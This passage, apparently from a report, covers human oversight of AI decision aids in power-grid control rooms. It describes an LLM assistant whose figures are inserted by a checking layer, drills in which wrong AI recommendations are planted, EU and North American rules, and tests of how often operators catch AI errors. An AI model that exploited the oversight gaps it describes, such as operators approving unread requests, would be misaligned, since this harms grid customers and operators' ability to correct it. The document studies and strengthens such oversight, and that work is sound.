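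The sessions showed that operators' decisions depend on both the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but the forecast may be badly wrong. The problem is clear close to real time, but by then they have little time to solve it. Koster and colleagues therefore designed a different way of working for each period.

For a sudden outage, the operator would limit the search to one region and less than five minutes, then choose a plan from the results. This would still be too slow if the operator had to decide by minute 5. For problems later the same day, the operator would fix the layout of one substation, ask the AI to optimise the others, and repeat this until a set of plans covered the likely conditions. A day ahead, the operator and the AI would compare different weather forecasts and test the strategies made for one forecast against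 another.

The day-ahead method looks most useful for catching errors. In the running example, a substation split looked safe because the forecast had too little sunshine. If the operator had tested the split against a sunnier forecast, the table would have shown red hours in time to choose another layout. The other two methods would keep the operator involved but wouldn't provide an independent check. An operator who refines a plan over five rounds may become more confident in it while the same error remains.

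Koster and colleagues also sketched an interface that shows a timeline of expected overloads up to 48 hours ahead, the strategies an operator has kept, and a record of the searches. The software would keep testing the chosen plan against new forecasts and alert the operator when it became less effective. They did not test the design with users.

### A language model that can't write its own numbers

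Language models add the risk of copied or invented figures. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant that prevents this and works with a computer model that represents the Greek transmission grid with 46 lines.

The operator asks a question in ordinary words. The language model picks one of nine permitted programs and fills in the details, such as the date. A separate layer of software checks the request, runs the program and gives the language model a list of labelled results. If F1 stands for a loading of 119% on a certain line at 14:00, the model must write "F1" in place of the figure, and the layer inserts the figure with its unit and time. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead. Every answer ends with the results it used, the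 program that produced them and the program's settings.

Three of the programs, including the one that simulates line outages, also need the operator's approval each time. None of the nine can switch equipment on the real grid.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 test tasks five times each. In the 331 answers covered by the number rule, every figure came from the grid software or the request. The whole process took about two seconds, including 12 milliseconds for the checks. When the researchers removed the layer, 39% of the same model's answers had properly supported numbers. Removing the layer also removed several other controls, so this comparison overstates what the number rule contributes. When they switched off only the summarising of results and the checking of answers, 93% of answers to numerical tasks were still supported.

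An answer could copy the data correctly and still be wrong, because the language model sometimes requested the wrong information. This happened in 11 of 310 ordinary requests. Five involved the wrong type of data, such as solar output instead of wind, three the wrong hour, two the wrong date, and one the wrong number of notifications. At that rate, an operator who asked 40 questions a shift would get one or two such answers. The real rate could be quite different, since the test questions came from templates and many were nearly identical.

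| Error | With this design |
|---|---|
| The model copies 119% as 91% | Removed, because the layer inserts the figure |
| The model invents a figure for missing data | Removed, because the layer blocks figures without a source |
| The model asks for the wrong day | Remains, but the date is on the screen |
| The model leaves out an important overload | Remains, because the answer lists only the results that the model chose to use |
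| The model draws the wrong conclusion from a correct figure | Remains, because the model still writes the commentary |
| The grid software uses a faulty network model | Remains, with every figure copied correctly |

The approval step has a similar weakness. In three tests, the language model was asked to simulate the loss of two lines but proposed simulating the loss of only one. The layer correctly waited for approval, but an operator who approved without noticing the error would have received accurate figures for a much milder event. A script stood in for the operator, so the tests didn't measure how often a person would notice.

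The accuracy of the figures also depends on the grid model. To recreate a given hour, the prototype divides the total measured demand equally among 20 points on the network. Real demand is not spread so evenly, so the loading shown for an individual line could be far from the true value even if the layer copied the model's figure correctly.

Mylonas and colleagues argue that operators can at least see a wrong request, because the answer names the data, date and hour. This is better than a fluent summary with no sources, but an operator who asked for wind output and expects to see it may not read the label. The researchers plan a control-room simulation to test whether operators catch these mistakes. Until then, a simple precaution would be to print the source and time in large type beside each figure instead of at the end of the answer.

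## Training that keeps operators able to work without the AI

A display can show the evidence against a bad recommendation, but the operator still has to look at it and know what to do next. Grid companies already train operators for rare emergencies, so they could add practice with AI errors to their existing drills and simulators.

### How grid operators qualify

Until the late 1970s, new operators learned the job from experienced colleagues. This was slow because a newcomer might wait years to see enough emergencies. The first training simulator for grid operators appeared in 1977, shortly before a blackout in New York City prompted the local company, Consolidated Edison, to install one. Simulators have since become a standard part of the rules in both North America and Europe, according to Bose, Podmore and Spanel (2023), a professor and two specialists from companies in the training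 business.

In North America, the people who run the high-voltage grid need a certificate from NERC. They pass an exam for one of four certificates, depending on the job, and then renew it every three years through continuing education. At least 30 hours of that education must be simulation training, which averages about ten hours a year. Tabletop exercises count as simulation training, so an operator may spend less time than that at a simulator.

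NERC's *PER-005-2* requires companies to take a systematic approach to training. Each company has to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability on its own grid and confirm that its staff can do them. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) point out in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that some of these tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. Companies responsible for the limits that guard against cascading blackouts also have to give emergency training on a simulator or similar technology.

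In *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), FERC, the US regulator, extended the training requirement to some staff who support the operators. This matters because some new AI tools, such as CAISO's assistant for outage requests, go to support staff first.

Europe has no common certificate for control-room operators. Under two EU regulations from 2017, each grid company trains its own operators, supervises them while they learn, certifies them and then keeps training them. The regulations call for simulators wherever these improve the training, and for joint training with neighbouring companies. In cross-border drills, operators have to deal with different national procedures and communicate in English, which is the first language of very few of them.

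Bose and colleagues find that the simulator requirements on both continents are not very specific. None of the requirements they describe covers working without an AI tool or catching its mistakes. A North American company could address this itself by adding "relieve an overload without the recommender" to its task list, which would oblige it to train operators for that task.

### The nuclear comparison

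Nuclear operators face much stricter rules, largely because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had alarms and warning indications but did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes how training then changed in the United States. Before the accident, simulators were uncommon and often too generic to match the trainee's plant. Afterwards, every plant had to have its own, and operators had to pass a simulator exam to get a licence. Training routinely covered abnormal events and teamwork, and the regulator began auditing lesson plans and instructors.

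A US reactor operator must complete a requalification programme at least every two years and pass an operating test every year to keep their licence. Grid operators in North America mostly keep their certificates by accumulating training hours. An operator can earn these hours by sitting through a drill while a colleague solves the problem, and might still fail a test.

Nuclear plants pay for simulator time. In a 1992 survey that Hall and colleagues cite, on-site simulators ran an average of 2,000 hours a year, about 38 hours a week. A nuclear simulator is also easier to keep up to date because it copies a single plant that changes slowly, while grid companies take lines in and out of service every day and keep connecting new solar parks.

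### Practising with the tool switched off

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice instead. The simplest way for a grid company to provide that practice is to turn off the AI recommender in the simulator and leave the rest of the energy management system (EMS) running. Operators then have to find the overload, choose a remedy and run the contingency analysis themselves.

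No experiment seems to have compared grid operators who practise this way with operators who don't. Companies have some experience with a harsher version, in which operators restore the grid without SCADA. In the 2017 review of eight organisations, FERC's reviewers described how to run such a drill on an ordinary simulator. The instructor disables remote control and monitoring, and the operators give their orders by voice. Support staff enter each switching step into the simulator, so everyone can see whether the orders would have worked.

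The few organisations that had tried these drills learned things they had not expected. Using their meter-reading forms, for example, helped them improve the forms. Another organisation had made videos of individual substations for staff who might be sent to an unfamiliar one. Switching off an AI tool for a day would probably reveal similar gaps, such as a manual procedure that nobody had updated since the tool arrived.

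Manual practice alone, however, doesn't ensure that people will catch an automated aid's errors. In an experiment on failure training, participants spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand. In the next session they had an automated aid, and when it gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. They had learned how to find the fault themselves but mostly didn't use that knowledge to check the aid. The experiment had no group without manual practice, so the practice may still have helped some of them.

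### Short refreshers

Skills decay without use, and a full simulator day every few months leaves long gaps between practice. Frank and Kluge tested whether a half-hour refresher could help and which kind worked best. In their waste-water experiment, students trained in the first week, some had a refresher in the second, and all started the plant again without help in the third.

One group practised by running the start-up four times with the manual at hand. Another took a skill test, a single start-up alone with the experimenter and no manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. A third rehearsed the steps on a computer without operating the plant, by putting them in order, filling in gaps and finding mistakes. The researchers ran the experiment with three versions of the task. This is the share of possible mistakes that each group made in the final start-up:

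| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence that branches | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Rehearsal without the plant | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Hands-on practice had the best results each time, although its lead over the skill test was statistically significant only for the branching task. On that task, the refreshers taken together did not significantly reduce mistakes (p = 0.085). Rehearsal looked worse when measured by how much purified gas the plant produced. On the branching task, people whose only refresher was rehearsing the steps the week before produced less than one litre on average, compared with 351 litres at the end of their training.

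Even the practice group's output on the fixed sequence fell by 37%, from 329 litres to 207, while output in the group without a refresher fell by 75%. The practice group did four start-ups in its half hour, compared with one for the test group, so its advantage may come from repetition rather than from the method.

The experiment cannot show how often an experienced operator would need a refresher. Its practical lesson is that operators with a spare half hour should work a problem on the simulator instead of reading the procedure.

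*What should I do now?* offers some support from industry, with two field studies in chemical companies. In one, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, made fewer errors and responded faster. Some of this improvement may come from getting used to the simulation, since the researchers measured the trainees repeatedly. In the other, 45 people had three short teamwork sessions during their working day, and their use of teamwork skills increased.

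### Letting operators see the tool fail

Practising a task by hand prepares operators for a tool that has stopped, but they need different training for a tool that keeps running and is wrong. The best experiment on this is in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). In it, 23 engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the steps to fix it. Participants could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes, but they had to click on each reading to see it.

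All participants heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it, then trained on ten faults. For half of the participants, the aid caught all ten. For the other half, it gave no alert for two, and the experimenter told these participants after each training block how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the people who had only been told about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid miss a fault. The groups were small (the percentages fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). The people who had seen the aid fail had also been checking more readings while no alarm was showing, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

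An operator who is only warned that a tool may fail doesn't learn how often it fails or what the screen looks like when it does. While the tool keeps working, every check that finds nothing makes the warning seem less relevant. By the tenth fault of the test, the people who had only been warned had watched the aid catch 19 faults out of 19, while the others had seen it miss two and knew that during a miss the screen looks ordinary except that the gas levels are drifting out of range.

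When the aid missed another fault a little later, only 22% of the people given just the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of the others. This fits the explanation, because by then the warned group had also learned from a real failure. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They also found that experiencing a failure had the stronger effect.

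Nobody knows how long the lesson lasts. Bahner and colleagues ran the training and the test on the same day, whereas an operator might go months between a drill and a real error. Part of the benefit may also come from the experimenter's feedback, in which case a company that plants an error without discussing it would gain less.

### Practice with one kind of error does not cover the others

On the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave the wrong diagnosis. The people who had seen it miss faults followed this advice about as often as everyone else. They had not been checking its diagnoses more carefully either, and both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed.

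The same laboratory had found the reverse in 2006. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn which part of a tool is unreliable and go on trusting the rest. Bahner and colleagues consider this good, because an operator should not stop trusting a whole system because one function is weak. But training then has to include failures of every function.

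For a grid company, this means planting at least missing warnings and wrong recommendations. Wrong recommendations have many causes, such as an outdated network file, a poor forecast or a limit that the tool doesn't check, and each shows up in different evidence. The experiments did not test whether practice with errors from one cause helps operators catch errors from another. Until someone tests this, it is safer to assume that it doesn't help and to plant errors of every kind.

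Operators also have to interpret the evidence they look at. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about one in five of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. An instructor would have to go through the readings with these people afterwards and ask what each one meant.

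The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The experiment's results are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since 18% of the people with failure training still missed the silent fault. Reducing misses from 80% to 18% would still be valuable in a control room, even if the reduction holds for only one kind of error.

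### Teaching how the AI works

Operators can also learn what a tool does, what data it uses and where it tends to go wrong, which is more specific than a warning that it may fail. In the ship-collision experiment and the rail study, understanding the software was associated with relying on it more. That doesn't show that such teaching helps people catch the software's mistakes.

Some errors seem hard to spot without training on how the tool works. If a layout tool checks line loading but not whether a town depends on a single line, an operator who doesn't know this has no reason to look. A useful lesson would cover each tool's inputs and how old they can be, the limits it checks and the ones it leaves to the operator, and its past mistakes with the readings that revealed them. The company would have to revise the lesson whenever the developer changed the software.

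Some operators may need this training more than others. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two simulator studies for the US nuclear regulator in which people carried out emergency procedures with automated help. People's trust in automation, measured before they started, predicted how they used and judged it. Watkins and colleagues suggest that instructors could aim training at people who expect automation to be perfect, though they did not test such training. Instructors could identify these people with a short questionnaire.

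### A sample year for one crew

The following plan is illustrative, and no company is known to use it. It gives a crew of four operators six eight-hour simulator days, each including two hours of briefing and discussion.

| Month | AI tool | Exercise | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Off | Overloads, voltage problems and outage requests by hand | None |
| March | On | 20 recommendations to judge | An outdated network file, a forecast with too little sunshine, a remedy that is too slow, and one missing warning |
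| May | Off | Restoration drill with neighbouring companies, the second half without SCADA | None |
| July | On | 20 recommendations to judge | None |
| September | Fails at the start of a busy morning | The day's work by hand | None |
| November | On | 20 recommendations to judge | Another outdated network file, a layout that leaves a town on one line, a misquoted line loading, and two missing warnings |

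Each operator gets 48 hours of training a year, half of it without the AI. In each of the other six months, the operator also spends half an hour of a quiet shift working one problem by hand on the simulator, which adds three hours a year.

On the days with the AI, each operator judges the recommendations alone before the crew discusses them, so nobody can leave the checking to a colleague. The July session contains no errors, and the crew doesn't know this beforehand. If every session had errors, operators would learn to look until they found one and then relax.

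Of the 60 recommendations in the year, six are wrong and 54 are right. A scoring rule that counts only caught errors would reward an operator who rejects everything. Counting correct decisions has the opposite flaw, because someone who accepts everything gets 54 out of 60. The plan therefore takes off nine points for following a wrong recommendation and one point for rejecting a right one:

| Operator | Wrong ones followed | Right ones rejected | Score |
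|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 6 | 0 | −54 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 54 | −54 |
| Checks, with a few mistakes | 1 | 4 | −13 |

With the weight of nine, accepting every recommendation scores as badly as rejecting every one, because there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one. To get credit for rejecting a recommendation, the operator also has to name the reading that contradicts it. The instructor scores the three missing warnings separately, since they give the operator no recommendation to accept or reject.

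In this plan, one recommendation in ten is wrong, far more than a company would accept in a tool it put into service. At a realistic rate of one in 1,000, the crew would most likely see no errors all year and learn nothing about them. The instructor should tell the operators the real rate, if the company knows it, so that they don't expect as many errors on the job and reject correct recommendations.

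### Newcomers

Experienced operators practise by hand to keep up a skill that newcomers are still acquiring. It seems sensible for newcomers to solve overloads, plan switching and check outage requests by hand before they get the AI. California's operators could spot bad dispatches because they had a sense of what a normal answer looks like, which newcomers would lack without this practice.

There is little direct evidence. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, everyone learned by hand first and most still followed a wrong diagnosis, so learning by hand first is not enough protection by itself. The study of customer-support agents had contrasting results, but those agents got quick feedback that grid trainees often lack.

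A simulator can supply that feedback. After learning the basics by hand, a trainee could solve a problem, look at the AI's answer, then run both to see which leaves the grid in better shape. This would take longer than either method alone. A company with enough trainees could test whether the extra time is worthwhile by starting half of them with the AI and half without, then giving both groups the same wrong recommendations a year later.

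Newcomers can start on a generic simulator rather than an exact copy of their control room. Bose and colleagues compare generic simulators to the simple ones on which pilots begin. PJM has used a made-up grid in a classroom with 30 parallel simulations and 120 users. Trainees can use such a grid to learn how power flows and how to relieve a line. They also need time on a model of their own grid and beside experienced colleagues to learn local details, such as which of their company's power stations is slow on cold mornings.

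As manual work gets rarer on shift, Svensson concludes, companies will need recurrent training to preserve it, along with more teaching about IT.

### AI as the trainer

AI could also help with the training itself. Cassiadoro and colleagues list a "smart" training simulator among the promising uses of automation in grid control rooms. Bose and colleagues describe how machine learning could use a simulator's records of the grid's state, the displays each operator opens and the actions each one takes to work out which cues the operator used and how they were thinking about the problem.

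A simpler measure, which Bahner and colleagues used in the laboratory, is the share of relevant readings an operator opens before accepting a recommendation. It needs no AI. Suppose five readings are relevant to a recommendation for line A: the flows on A and B, the state of the third line, the time stamp of the network file and the power station's past response times. An operator who opens three of them before accepting scores 0.6. An instructor can calculate this score even when the recommendation is right, and so can find out which operators have stopped checking before any of them misses an error. The score would not identify operators who open all five readings and still draw the wrong conclusion.

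Software can also help write the exercises. Instructors already use contingency analysis to find a chain of failures that would spread across the grid unless the operator acts within 30 minutes. Many simulators can load a real situation captured from the control room. A company could save the cases where its AI tool was wrong and replay them for every crew, which would be better practice than errors an instructor invents.

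An AI that writes both the recommendations and the exercises might leave out problems it fails to recognise, so people should choose at least some of the planted errors, preferably from real incidents.

### What it costs

The largest expense is probably covering operators' shifts while they train. A company with six crews like the one in the plan would have to cover 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 shifts a year. If an operator works 180 shifts a year, that is 80% of a full-time job, not counting instructors and the people who maintain the simulator. In a control room already short of experienced staff, training days are likely to be cut first in a busy month.

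The simulator has to resemble the real grid closely enough for the lesson to apply. Companies often buy one with a new EMS so that the screens match, and many use their backup control centre for training. The grid model and the exercises need continuous updating. The common type of simulator recalculates the grid once a second and assumes that all generators in a connected area turn at the same frequency, so it could not reproduce the swings between Iberia and eastern Europe before the 2025 blackout. Newer simulators that recalculate about every ten milliseconds can represent such fast changes, but they need data that the EMS usually doesn't hold.

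If the AI tool in the simulator reads the same grid model as the simulator, its model is always right, and operators never practise catching the errors caused by an outdated file, which is the practice they most need. The instructor has to give the tool a different file on purpose. The company also has to install each new version of the tool in the simulator, or the crew will train for the weaknesses of an old one.

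Practising by hand on the live grid is fully realistic and needs no simulator, but a mistake can cut off customers. It is safer for the operator to work out a plan on a quiet evening with the AI's answer hidden, then compare the two and run the contingency analysis before sending any command. This doesn't work for emergencies, when there is no time to do the job twice, or for restoration, which nobody can rehearse on a grid that is supplying customers.

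In large simulator drills, operators give each other orders by telephone, sometimes on the host company's own phone system. Bose and colleagues warn participants to be careful not to give a drill order to someone running the real grid by accident. A separate conference line for the drill removes most of that risk.

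## Legal duties and tests of whether oversight works

European law will require human oversight of some grid AI, and North American standards require grid companies to have competent operators with the power to act. Neither sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that operators must catch. Even after training its operators, a company would have to measure that share to know whether they catch enough.

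### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules on human oversight cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14* gives the wording as of July 2026. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias.

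The article includes no test or pass mark for "effectively". A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual. In the spacecraft experiment, most people who received only a warning still missed the aid's first silent failure.

Another article requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A grid company that builds its own tool, as TenneT did, could have both sets of duties.

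These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes those in electricity supply.

Systems already in use by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Other organisations could run a high-risk tool for years without meeting Article 14, and might put off improving it to keep the exemption.

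Companies already have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whichever AI systems they use. Since July 2026, however, the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. A lesson on a tool's inputs and limits would help a company comply, even if the lesson didn't help any operator catch an error.

### Which grid tools are high-risk

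The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply. Under the July 2026 definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An explanatory passage in the same regulation excludes AI meant only for purposes such as assisting users or optimising performance. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the authorities must have designated the company using the tool as a "critical entity".

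The draft guidelines date from May 2026. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, includes these for electricity:

| What the AI does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for the operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control room of an impending outage | Not high-risk |
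| Forecasts demand | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk, although errors can affect grid stability |

The first two are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks an anomaly is often deciding about grid stability. The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also incomplete. It argues that a warning tool is one precaution among several and that a false warning does not cause an outage, but a missing warning can leave operators believing that the grid is safe, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003.

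None of the examples is close to a tool that recommends grid layouts. A developer could call such a tool optimisation because it finds cheap ways to relieve lines, while a regulator could point out that it exists to keep the grid within its limits. If the developer's view were accepted, Article 14 would not apply to the kind of AI advice that grid operators most need to check.

The guidelines are not law, but Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects authorities to start from them when classifying a system. It reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft came out before the July definition of a safety component, so its examples may change.

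### North America

The binding North American standards apply to grid companies and their operators, whatever software they use. NERC's TOP-001 standard requires a grid company to keep its area reliable by acting itself or giving instructions. Power stations and local distribution companies must follow those instructions unless doing so would be impossible, unsafe or illegal. The company must also make sure someone assesses the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes, so it remains responsible if an AI tool gets the assessment wrong. The competence standard, PER-005-2, requires a task list, but the list doesn't have to include catching an AI's mistakes.

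NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but it is only guidance. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, the paper describes a surge in research and products as the grid gets more complex. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC's response to the US Department of Energy, concentrates on AI's potential benefits for reliability. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, is more cautious. Its December 2024 guidance warns that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI affects operations.

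New York has started by finding out how its utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities until 16 November to list every use of AI and disclose their policies on it. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls this an audit, although so far it is mainly a demand for information. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", and it will compare the policies with accepted frameworks for AI governance, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and state what type of model they use.

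The order is binding on New York's utilities and covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. They therefore have to list demand forecasters, which the EU's draft guidelines exclude as low-risk. The lists should show where operators depend on AI, but the commission would also have to ask for test results to learn whether operators catch AI errors.

### Four conditions on a night shift

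*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in earlier work. The person overseeing the AI needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose that at 3:40 a.m. a tool recommends splitting a substation to relieve line A, based on yesterday's network file. The operator can easily reject the advice, but must then start shifting output between two power stations within five minutes. If company rules require a manager to approve the extra cost, and the manager takes ten minutes to answer the phone, the operator lacks the power to intervene in time.

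Access to the facts means knowing enough about the AI and the effects of overriding it. Here the operator needs to see the date of the network file and the live reading from the line that the file wrongly shows as in service. Knowing whether the tool checks voltage would also help.

Tiredness can cause self-control to fail, as it probably did at Texas City. A grid company can limit this through its rosters and by having a second person on shift at night.

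Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Ditz and colleagues mention saboteurs and poor working conditions that wear down motivation. Badly chosen incentives seem a more likely problem in a control room than sabotage. For example, if the company paid a bonus for keeping costs down, the operator would have a reason to prefer the free substation split to the paid remedy.

A company can check most of this cheaply by reviewing its rules, screens, rosters and bonus schemes. That would expose many weaknesses, but an operator who meets all four conditions can still miss an error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person also detects its errors and decides whether to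 override it. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

### How many errors to plant

A company can test whether its operators detect errors by planting wrong recommendations in simulator exercises. If they catch all of 29 independent errors, the result supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of such errors. Operators with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would get a perfect score only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and those with a lower rate would do so less often. With 28 errors, the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit.

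This is a hard test to pass, because a single miss means failure. A longer test can allow a few misses and still give 95% confidence:

| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance of passing if operators really catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

A failed test therefore does not prove that operators catch fewer than 90% of errors. The company should choose the number of test errors in advance, because if it kept repeating the short test, operators would eventually pass by luck. To show a catch rate of 99%, operators would have to catch 299 errors without a miss.

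The errors also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. In the sample training year, each operator judges six wrong recommendations. A company with 24 operators would collect 144 judgements, but if every crew got the same exercises, these would cover only six different errors, and one obvious error could add 24 catches to the total. Giving each of the six crews its own exercises would raise the number of different errors to 36.

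The result also applies only to the kinds of error tested. If all 29 errors came from outdated network files, a perfect score would not show that operators notice missing limits. It would also not cover missing warnings, which need a separate count.

The company also has to decide what counts as catching an error. Rejecting bad advice does not protect the grid if the operator finds nothing to replace it. A strict test would count a catch only if the operator also put a workable remedy in place before the deadline. This would test all four steps, from noticing the error to acting in time.

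### Why live operation is not enough

Instead of planting errors, a company could count how often operators catch real ones, but an accurate tool makes too few errors for this to be practical. If a day-ahead tool gives one recommendation each evening and is wrong once in 1,000 evenings, collecting 29 errors would take about 79 years.

Tools that give advice all day would supply cases faster, but the company would learn only of errors that operators catch or that cause visible trouble. Suppose a tool makes ten errors, operators catch six, and one of the other four overloads a line. The company would calculate a catch rate of six out of seven, or 86%, when the true rate was 60%. Recalculating old recommendations with the measurements that came in later would uncover some of the missing cases.

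Operators in simulator tests know they are being watched and may check more carefully than on an ordinary night. A good score shows that they can catch AI errors, but they may catch fewer on shift.

### Counting good advice that operators reject

An operator could pass by rejecting everything, so the test, like the training sessions, has to include correct recommendations too. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, a test with 29 errors would need 261 correct recommendations. If operators rejected five of those 261, the false rejection rate would be 1.9%, and the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 4%. A rate of 4% could still be a problem on shift, where an operator who received 7,200 recommendations a year would reject nearly 290 good ones.

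To test for Gaube and colleagues' highest level, the company could have some operators solve the problems in the same exercises without the AI, and try applying the AI's advice without an operator. If the AI alone did better than operators with the AI, the operators' overrides would be doing more harm than good in those exercises.

### The AI4REALNET evaluation

AI4REALNET, an EU research project, has designed a broader evaluation for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. The researchers use simulators of all three fields, with separate software agents that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and measure how well the system recovers. They have also prepared ways to assess the workload, trust and user experience of the people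 involved.

The project covers things that planted errors alone would not test, such as how well the AI withstands an attack and how it affects people over the long term. But the report gives no results from real operators, so it does not show whether the indicators predict who will catch an error. Trust and workload could both look good while operators followed bad advice, much as self-ratings in the formaldehyde experiment did not reveal a loss of awareness. The scenarios would be more useful for judging oversight if they also included wrong recommendations, and if evaluators counted how often operators caught these and how often they rejected correct ones. TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions had the same gap.

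### When the operator gets the blame

Critics commonly object that human checks may serve mainly to give a company someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. Suppose the night-shift operator approves the substation split and a town loses power. The log shows the operator's name beside the approval, and both the company and the tool's developer can use that record to blame the operator, even if the screen never showed the date of the network file.

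The objection is strong against oversight that exists only on paper. A company might have a trained operator, an override button and a written policy, and still not know whether that operator could catch an AI error. Current law in Europe and North America doesn't require the company to find out.

The best response is to divide oversight among several groups and measure how well it works. Gaube and colleagues propose layers in which the person on shift corrects individual outputs, developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance staff enforce the rules. If outdated network files kept causing bad recommendations, the developers would have to fix the problem because operators on shift could not.

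Measuring how often operators miss errors also makes it harder to blame one operator unfairly for a miss. If operators had missed 40% of similar errors in tests under the same conditions, the company would have known before the town lost power that the check was weak.

Taking all responsibility away from operators could make the grid less safe, because people in the experiments Stein reviewed made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable. But if a company punished operators for every miss, they would have a reason to reject any recommendation they doubted, and false rejections would probably rise.
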